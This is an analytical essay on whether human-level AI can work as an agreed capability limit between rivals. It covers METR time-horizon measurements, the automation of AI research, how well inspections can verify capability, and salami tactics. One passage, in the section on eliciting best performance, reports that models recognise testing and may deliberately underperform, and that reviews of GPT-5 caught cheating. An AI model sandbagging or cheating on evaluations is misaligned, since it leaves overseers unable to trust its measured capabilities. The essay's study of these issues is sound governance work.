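METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model at the start of 2026 had a horizon of about five hours, and that a model released two and a half months after that one had a horizon of about twelve. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that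 public models reached up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks along the way, so the figures don't form a single series, but taken at face value, the rise from one hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings in twenty months.

No point on this curve is human level. There are several obvious candidates, all units of working time, such as a day, a week or a year. At the current rate, AI's time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a 40-hour week in about two months, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years. METR's measurements are also too imprecise to separate these reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval around Cotra's twelve hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is less than a working day to more than a working week. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people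 take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The other much-discussed curve of 2026, pretraining loss, does have a bend. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. They give the model "I really like", take the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate", and compute the negative logarithm. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

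Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, the probability a typical prediction gave to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

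The size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small.

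The acceleration is probably real, but it is a change in speed, and a limit needs a difference between the capabilities on either side of it. Faster progress passes through the same levels in less time. When horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 4.5 per cent a week. A company that has agreed to stop at 27 hours can ask why it shouldn't stop at 28 instead, which is less than a week's progress away, and then ask the same about 29. Schelling's bargainer likewise had no obvious place to stop after retreating from 50 per cent to 49.

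In practice, capability rises in jumps from one model to the next. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's models and thought it fitted a jump at the Mythos generation, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A company could stop in the gap between two models. But each company's gaps fall at different capability levels, so a limit set at a gap that suits one company may leave its rival a generation behind.

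The measures also differ on where the breaks are. Techkoll reports that two indices that combine many tests into a single capability score show no bend in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which helps on the tests but doesn't show up in the loss. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether one model is a big leap or a small step beyond another. For example, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, in METR's data, going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

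This weakens the continuity argument a little, because a curve that looks smooth on one scale might have a step on a better one. It weakens the case for a stopping place much more, because rivals can't expect each other to find a break obvious if it appears on one respectable measure and disappears on another.

### When AI does the research

Progress might change more fundamentally once AI can do AI research without people. Researchers already use AI to write code and run experiments, which helps them build better AI that can take over more of the work. But the work that people still have to do limits how fast research can go. If people must do a share h of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes 1/h times as fast as it would without AI. That is twice as fast when the share is a half and a hundred times as fast when it is a hundredth. When the share reaches zero, human working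 speed no longer limits research. A laboratory can then add researchers by adding chips, and each improvement to the AI improves its whole research staff.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast research problems get harder. In a standard model from growth economics, software of quality A improves at a proportional rate of L^λ / A^β, where L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder each improvement gets. With a fixed human staff, progress slows as A rises. If the software does the research, L grows in proportion to A, and the rate becomes A^(λ−β).

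If λ is larger than β by 0.3, each doubling of quality takes 19 per cent less time than the one before, and the doublings keep getting shorter until something else runs out, such as chips for experiments. If λ is smaller than β by 0.3, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last and there is no explosion. Nobody has measured the difference well enough to be sure which is larger.

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

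By then, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries, so it doesn't show that research goes three times as fast.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports uneven results in OpenAI's November figures. The company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the length of task the agents can complete with 80 per cent reliability on real work inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central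 estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. Naam acknowledges objections to the comparison, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but a system that needs checking every quarter of an hour is still some way from doing research alone.

Anthropic may be further along. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By the arithmetic above, a doubled pace would mean that AI had taken over only half of the work.

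Some observers think these accelerations may have ordinary causes. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when its AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. The likely cause at OpenAI was a new method of training models to reason, which Anthropic perhaps adopted later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI's loss curve bent because the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once.

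Controlled evidence is getting harder to collect. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while later models speed them up. METR can no longer measure the size of the speedup, partly because some programmers won't take part in a trial that might make them work without AI.

The 2026 data are what one would expect from a feedback loop in which people still do an essential part of the work. They neither show a break yet nor rule one out. Any break may come gradually, as the human share of the work falls from a tenth to a twentieth to a hundredth. It also depends specifically on AI's ability to do AI research. AI could take over that research while still worse than people at much else, or surpass them at most other things while research still needed human judgment.

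### Do systems that imitate people level off?

A limit near human level would work better if AI progress naturally stalled there than if it accelerated. If it stalled, going further would be slow and expensive, so neither side would give up much by stopping.

One reason to expect a natural break near human level is that language models learn from text that people wrote. A perfect imitator of people would do what people do, and the text contains no examples of performance beyond what humans have reached. On this view, more data and bigger models bring AI closer to the best human performance but not past it.

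Even pretraining on human text need not limit a model to human-level capability. A model learns from millions of authors and can combine more knowledge than any one of them has. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. For example, a scientist reporting the result of an experiment only has to copy it down, but a model has to work out the result to predict it.

Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This lets the model find methods that nobody has demonstrated. Go provides the clearest test. A version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself won 89 of 100 games against its predecessor, which had also learned from human examples.

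Developers of language models add reinforcement learning after pretraining, so we can see roughly what each contributes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Don't Worry About the Vase similarly interprets OpenAI's curve as showing that pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining. Capability therefore kept improving in those years, even if imitation through pretraining levelled off.

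Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts. In Go the rules decide who won, and in programming and mathematics a computer can often check the answer. The research institute Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's November tests included some of that work. METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. But in a year the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, so progress has not obviously stalled even here.

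The argument from imitation may therefore hold for a time in fields where success is hard to score. It has already failed in mathematics, where AI has helped to prove things that no human could. A plateau in philosophical argument but not in programming would make AI's abilities more uneven, and it wouldn't slow a developer interested mainly in programming.

### When AI can do the whole job

The effects on society might change sharply even if capability and research both advanced smoothly. If AI can do nine of the ten equal tasks that make up a job, the employer still needs a person for the tenth, and that person may be worth more than before, since one worker can now get through ten times as much. If AI then learns the tenth task, an improvement about as large as each earlier one, the employer no longer needs anyone for the job.

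Reliability produces a similar effect, because a small improvement at each step can turn a system that usually fails at a long job into one that almost always succeeds. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the job correctly 36 per cent of the time, so someone has to watch it. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and an employer might let it work unsupervised.

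These thresholds are real, but each belongs to a particular job. OpenAI's agents can already monitor most training runs but still fail at most of the hard coding, so they have taken over only part of a researcher's job. The last task that AI learns to do differs from job to job, and AI will reach those tasks in different years. Automation might therefore rise steadily across the whole economy, even if thousands of individual jobs were each lost suddenly. Society as a whole would see a sharp break only if a great many jobs had the same last task, perhaps learning on the job or working for weeks without supervision, and AI mastered it all at once.

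### Which break does Schelling's argument need?

In Schelling's account, the line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not depend on a break in explosive power. Every nuclear weapon, whatever its size, splits or fuses atomic nuclei, and no conventional weapon does, so people could draw the line at the mechanism and ignore the size. There is no such difference in mechanism at human level. An AI system slightly above it has the same kind of parts and training as one slightly below. In this respect, "no AI beyond human level" is less like "no nuclear weapons" than like a maximum bomb size, which Schelling doubted anyone could have kept to.

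A break in consequences could make up for the lack of a break in capability. If crossing some level let research run out of control or put most people out of work, rivals would have a strong reason to want a limit and a vivid way to describe it. They would still have to connect those consequences to a point both could name in advance. Mass unemployment, for example, would happen job by job rather than at a single moment.

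Convention might still establish human level as a limit, as it did the thirty-eighth parallel. "Human" is at least as familiar a reference point, and everyone would understand roughly what it meant. But human level is harder to locate precisely than the parallel, which any two surveyors could have put in the same place.

The most plausible natural break is the point where AI takes over research, and rivals might agree to set a limit there. That limit would differ from human level, because an AI could automate research and still be unable to run a shop.

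## Can rivals tell when the line has been reached?

Rivals can't see each other's AI capability the way armies can see a river crossing, so someone has to test the system and report the result. METR's time-horizon measurements, which compare AI with people fairly directly, are probably the best-documented tests for this purpose. METR designed them for research, but an inspector enforcing an agreement would have to follow much the same steps.

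### Choosing the tasks and timing the people

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes self-contained tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose answers a computer can score. Most real jobs also involve dealing with other people, remembering earlier projects and producing work that only a person can judge. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A developer that wanted its AI to look weak would therefore ask for messier tasks than its accuser would.

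METR then pays people to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each task, so "human level" on this test means the level of a competent newcomer. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be quicker.

METR's time-horizon test uses a small sample of tasks. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it had about 230 in March 2026, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. METR averages the times of people who succeed at a task, and a researcher estimates the time if nobody has succeeded or tried. About 80 per cent of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and the same share of researchers' estimates fall within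 a factor of four. METR doesn't count failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise AI time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a comparison closer to the usual meaning of "human level". People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the post measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. The trend suggested that AI would match people at all task lengths in about 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human failures little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. This objection is fair, but it means that the position of the line depends partly on the testers' pay.

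Tests also run out of hard tasks. Cotra reports that in early 2026 METR's test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, the test can put a lower bound on its ability but not the upper bound an inspector needs to enforce a capability cap.

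Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Governments could afford that, but the tasks would not stay hard for long. At the current rate of progress, models' time horizons would grow from 27 to 32 hours in less than a month.

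Kinniment and colleagues extended the test in November 2026, but the new version is tied less closely to human performance. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of its human times are estimates. The new version also includes only a few tasks that call for judgement, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

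Cotra raises the deeper problem that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. A team can usually split a large software project into parts that take a few weeks each. If AI agents can do the same, an agent with a horizon of 80 hours might be able to work on projects of any size, and rivals would learn little more about what an agent could do from a longer horizon. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since splitting up a project well is itself a long task.

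### Getting the model's best performance

A model needs software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and manages its work from step to step. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers check whether the model cheated or needed higher limits. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

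A poor choice at any of these steps lowers the score. An adapter made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, and a developer that wanted a low score could choose not to look for one. Honest developers also overlook ways to raise a score. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting advanced AI, points out that better scaffolds and further training can extend a model's abilities in ways its developers did not foresee. A model could be below the line when an inspector tests it and above it six months later, even if nobody has built a new model.

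A model may also deliberately do badly, since recent models often recognise when they are being tested. METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped to show that this was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in the results. Both checks relied on OpenAI's cooperation, and a developer trying to hide a breach would have a strong incentive to withhold the reasoning or answer falsely.

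### Turning the results into a number

METR assumes that a model's chance of success at a task falls with the task's length along a particular curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR chooses the h and β that best fit all the model's results, so even very short tasks affect the estimate of h.

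METR's curve-fitting can give a better model a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, it dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now fall more steeply. In another check, METR left out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the total, and the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

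*How to game the METR plot* says that just 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025". It argues that because the task topics are public, a developer can raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. Under a cap, developers could lower their scores by leaving such material out of their training data.

### What the rival gets to see

Developers today want high scores, which attract customers and investors. A cap would give them a reason to want low scores, or to test their best models only in private. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and warns readers not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable models. Companies have stronger models in-house. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimated speedup in Anthropic's progress rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times when its recent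 internal models are added to its public ones.

METR's autumn 2026 investigation of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an inspection. Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs, computing power and internal test scores, and let it interview staff. After a few months' work, METR estimated that progress was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

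According to METR, Anthropic said its heavy redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A cap would create the same problem, because evidence that a company is below the line may also help its rivals reach it. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, so inspectors could perhaps give rivals a verdict without the evidence. The rivals would then have to trust the inspectors, and China's government might not accept the word of an American non-profit about an American company.

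### Seven months of honest disagreement

There will be a range of capability in which two honest rivals can disagree about whether a system has crossed the line. The larger the measurement error, the wider that range. In March 2026 METR put the uncertainty in its time horizon estimates at "often a factor of 2 in both directions", mainly because results depend so much on which tasks are in the test.

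Suppose two rivals agree to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. If a model's measured horizon is between 20 and 80 hours, its true horizon could be on either side of 40, so the rival can reasonably say that it has reached the line and its developer can reasonably say that it hasn't. Going from 20 hours to 80 takes two doublings, which is 7.2 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

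The best public models, at 27 hours, are already inside this band. The dispute would have begun about a month and a half before they reached 27 hours and would last more than five months afterward.

In general, if the error is a factor of k either way and horizons double every T months, the band lasts 2 × T × log₂(k) months. The table also shows how long the band lasts with two other errors mentioned earlier, and with the slower growth of 2019 to 2025.

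| Uncertainty in the time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 either way | 7 months | 14 months |
| Factor of 2.3 either way (ErnestScribbler) | 9 months | 17 months |
| 5.3 to 66 hours (the interval for Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 months | 25 months |

Faster progress shortens the dispute but does not make it less serious. If the disputed range extends a factor of two either way, models at the end of it have four times the time horizon of those at the beginning, regardless of the pace of progress. Faster progress also leaves the two sides less time to settle the dispute.

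Rivals could remove much of this uncertainty by defining the line as a particular score on a particular test. They would then have to agree only on whether a model had reached that score, not on its true horizon, and a badly chosen task would affect both sides' models. The 40-hour line would then be a convention, like the thirty-eighth parallel. But the rivals would first have to agree on the tasks, and developers could keep a model's score below the line while improving abilities the test doesn't measure.

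That choice could matter far more than the measurement error. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. One side could cite METR's tasks as evidence that the other had reached the line, and the accused side could cite its own employees' experience in reply.

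### How the companies' own thresholds have fared

AI companies have already tried to define thresholds by comparison with people. The best documented example is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives the October 2024 wording, under which a model reached the threshold if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years' growth in effective training compute, at the average rate of 2018 to early 2024, within a single year. In March 2025 Anthropic split these criteria into separate thresholds, each with its own required safeguards.

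By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether the model, with up to three months of work on its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic went back to the five who gave the more worrying answers. It found that each had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it reported the final count as none out of 16. It did not go back to the other eleven, so the follow-up could only lower the count. The five may well have been mistaken, but a rival would not accept the follow-up as proof.

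Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy the same month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if a model reaches the automated-research threshold, Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public "roadmap", which the company calls "ambitious but achievable".

According to Mowshowitz, Cotra wrote in November, after reading METR's report on Anthropic, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The 2024 threshold amounts to a doubling of the earlier pace, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times runs from well below that to well above it. METR also used a later baseline period and a different measure. Cotra may be right, but someone at Anthropic could read the same numbers and disagree in good faith.

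Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its help, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is hard even for the people who work with OpenAI's automated "research intern" to judge whether thousands of copies of it are worth one mid-career engineer per researcher. The comparison with 2024 also gets harder as fewer people remember working without AI or are willing to go back to it.

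OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly tied AGI to profits, but under an agreement announced in October 2025, "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI 2025). A great deal of money depended on the panel's decision, because OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

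The panel did not last long enough to matter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through the two companies' announcements. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. In April they announced that revenue payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. When OpenAI's president said in September that AGI had more or less arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether it had.

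OpenAI and Microsoft were partners with a contract that courts could enforce and unusually good access to the technology, but they still replaced the threshold with a date. Their panel also had an easier job than an inspector enforcing a cap would, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI and so had a reason to offer evidence. A developer under a cap would have to stop if it declared that it had reached the line.

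### A checklist for deterrence

MIRI's paper examines what happens when there is no contract and each side relies on threats. It responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any AI project by the other that could upset the balance of power. MIRI draws on the general theory of deterrence for seven conditions that such a threat has to meet:

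1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring side can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side could gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI doubts that MAIM meets several of these conditions, but thinks its main failing is the lack of clear lines that states can monitor. Such lines are hard to draw partly because AI abilities improve together. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it wants to, so it is hard to ban better AI research models without also banning better programming models. Developers also can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding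 security flaws in software. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, perhaps from stolen messages in which the developers themselves sound unsure.

Inspections would help, and the MAIM proposal suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but its threat to respond is not credible enough to secure inspections until it can already tell.

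### Is it enough to catch gross breaches?

Rivals may not need to agree about every borderline case. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that this would take months to produce a superintelligence and would "be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". On this view, it doesn't matter much if two governments disagree about whether a system is slightly above human level, as long as both would recognise one that is far above it.

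This is a good answer to some of the measurement problems. If an inspector could test a system properly, noise in the human times and quirks in METR's curve could not hide a horizon a hundred times the permitted one. In the 40-hour example, the rivals could agree to treat only a measured horizon of 80 hours or more as a breach, so an honest developer would face few false accusations.

This would delay any response. If the test understated a model's ability by a factor of two, the model would cross the 40-hour line when it measured 20 hours, but the other side would have no agreed breach to point to until two doublings later. Those doublings would take the same seven months, and running the tests and deciding on a response would add to that. MIRI thinks this is too late if the line is automated research, since some people expect such research to move too fast for a rival to notice and stop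 it.

A gross breach may also be hard to see from outside. People learned that AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis because Anthropic's mathematician published the proof, but a company hiding a breach would publish nothing. Running thousands of AI researchers would require a large data centre, which a satellite can photograph, but the photographs wouldn't show whether the building was running AI programmers for paying customers instead. MIRI similarly argues that the step from permitted software development to a decisive weapon is short.

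Waiting for a gross breach is therefore reasonable only if the line is set low enough that a rival can be past it for several months without doing irreversible harm. People who would allow human-level AI and ban only superintelligence are betting that the gap between the two is wide enough for this. MIRI would rather not depend on that gap, and wants states to draw their lines earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

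## Does a vague line give way step by step?

The Greek philosopher Eubulides is said to have asked how many grains of sand make a heap. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain to something that is not a heap never seems to turn it into one. Anyone who accepts both statements must conclude that no amount of sand is a heap. Philosophers call this puzzle the sorites, after the Greek word for heap.

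A developer could use the same argument against a limit at human level. An AI system with a time horizon of one minute is plainly not beyond human level. If a system with a horizon of n minutes is not beyond human level, then one with a horizon of n + 1 minutes isn't either, because nobody would halt a project over one extra minute. After 119,999 steps, the developer can conclude that a system that can do work that takes a skilled person a year, or 2,000 working hours, is not beyond human level.

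The argument also works in the other direction. A rival can start with the system that does a year's work, subtract a minute at a time, and conclude that a pocket calculator is over the line. Neither side can easily say which step in the other's argument is wrong.

Philosophers also disagree about how adding one grain at a time eventually makes a heap. Timothy Williamson argues that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can know the number. Others argue that "one more grain makes no difference" is very nearly true each time, and that the tiny errors add up over thousands of steps. Even if Williamson is right, his answer would not help rivals, since they can't agree to stop at a boundary that nobody can know. If small errors do add up, rivals could at least take the precaution of comparing each new system with a fixed baseline rather than with the system before it. They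 would then see the total change since the baseline, but would still not know how much change is too much.

### Salami tactics

People can exploit the sorites argument without believing it. Salami tactics work in the same way, since each step past the limit goes only slightly further than the one before. The name goes back at least to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. *Salami Tactics* (2021), by the political scientist Richard Maass, recounts Rákosi's claim in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

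In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote that a child must have invented the method. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which does not yet count as being "in". Then he stands up, and no more of him is in the water than before. He starts to wade without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

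Schelling also described how states probe a limit without admitting it. A state that meets resistance says the intrusion was accidental or unauthorised, and withdraws without losing face. If nobody objects, it continues, and the intrusion becomes a precedent. An AI company could similarly describe a model that exceeds the limit as a research prototype, or as the result of a training run that went better than expected. If its rivals didn't object, the company could turn the model into a product.

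The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe an imaginary case of this kind in Cold War Berlin. After some border clashes, the Soviets send in a division to keep things calm. They then close the corridor to West Berlin, calling this an exercise of sovereignty, and East Germany offers to supply the city. At each stage the Western powers have to decide whether this is an invasion, and the Soviets hold Berlin before they have decided.

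MIRI expects the same trouble with a red line at automated AI research. AI's help to researchers will increase smoothly, so a rival may never be able to point to the moment the other side crossed the line.

Letting a small breach pass also makes it harder to object to the next one. Schelling wrote that if the United States let the Soviets take California and then attacked in full force when they tried to take Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise". A government that accepted a rival's 50-hour system would likewise find it harder to object to a 55-hour one.

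Maass identifies conditions that make salami tactics attractive to a state, including that retaliation would seriously harm the side that retaliates, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, the state can easily take what it wants without asking, and it can calm fears about what it will take next. AI seems to meet the first three. Sabotaging a rival's data centre could start a war, the rival's engineers can't unlearn how they built a model, and a company can train one in private before anyone objects. Calming fears would be harder for a company that has always followed each model with a better one.

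### Four weaknesses of red lines

The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states get around limits that their adversaries have set. His talk *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) describes an armed criminal who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man, threaten to shoot unless he hands the wallet over, or grab the wallet and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. Altman calls the last method a fait accompli, a limited gain that one side imposes in the hope that the other will put up with it.

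States have done this surprisingly often. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only one, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, led to war. His doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 had targeted a grey area, meaning either an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Ambiguity may not have caused all of these grabs, since states also tend to want land they already claim, but it probably made them easier to get away with.

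Altman argues that a red line is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. A limit at human level has all four weaknesses to some degree. It is arbitrary because nothing about the technology changes at that level, imprecise because respectable definitions of human level differ, and hard to verify because developers can influence the tests.

An incomplete line leaves open another way to get what it was supposed to prevent. In the Berlin crisis of 1948–49, one of Altman's cases, the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin without firing on anyone. Instead of sending an armed convoy, the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, so the Soviets would have had to shoot first to stop them. Each side got around the other's limit without breaking it. An AI company could do the same by running a hundred thousand copies of a system exactly at human level,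 or by building separate systems, each superhuman at one part of a job. Better definitions would not prevent this, because the company would be obeying the rule.

Such manoeuvres depend on an opponent who hesitates to strike first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review of a 2018 article by Altman, describes a case where they failed. In 1999 Pakistani troops slipped across the Line of Control in Kashmir and occupied Indian positions near Kargil without overt force. India attacked as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan eventually lost what it had gained, partly because of American diplomacy. A state that expects this reaction to a small breach has much less reason to try one.

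### A model of the disputed band

A simple model shows that whether a vague line gives way step by step depends heavily on when rivals respond. The line is again at 40 hours, with a disputed band from 20 to 80. If we call the line L and measure capability in doublings of the time horizon, the band runs from L − w to L + w, where w is one doubling. Everyone permits systems below the band and condemns those above it.

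Suppose the rivals respond only to breaches that nobody can deny. A developer then has no reason to stop at 40 hours and will go on to just under 80, so the working ceiling is L + w. This is twice the agreed level, but it is still a ceiling, and rivals who foresee it can announce a limit of 40 hours if they want to keep systems below 80.

The ceiling disappears if each level that goes unchallenged becomes the new standard. Suppose a developer builds a system half a doubling above the line, at 57 hours, and its rival does nothing. Both sides come to regard 57 hours as normal, and the disputed band moves up to 28 to 113 hours. Another half doubling takes the line to 80 hours, and after four rounds in all it is at 160, a level everyone would have condemned at the start.

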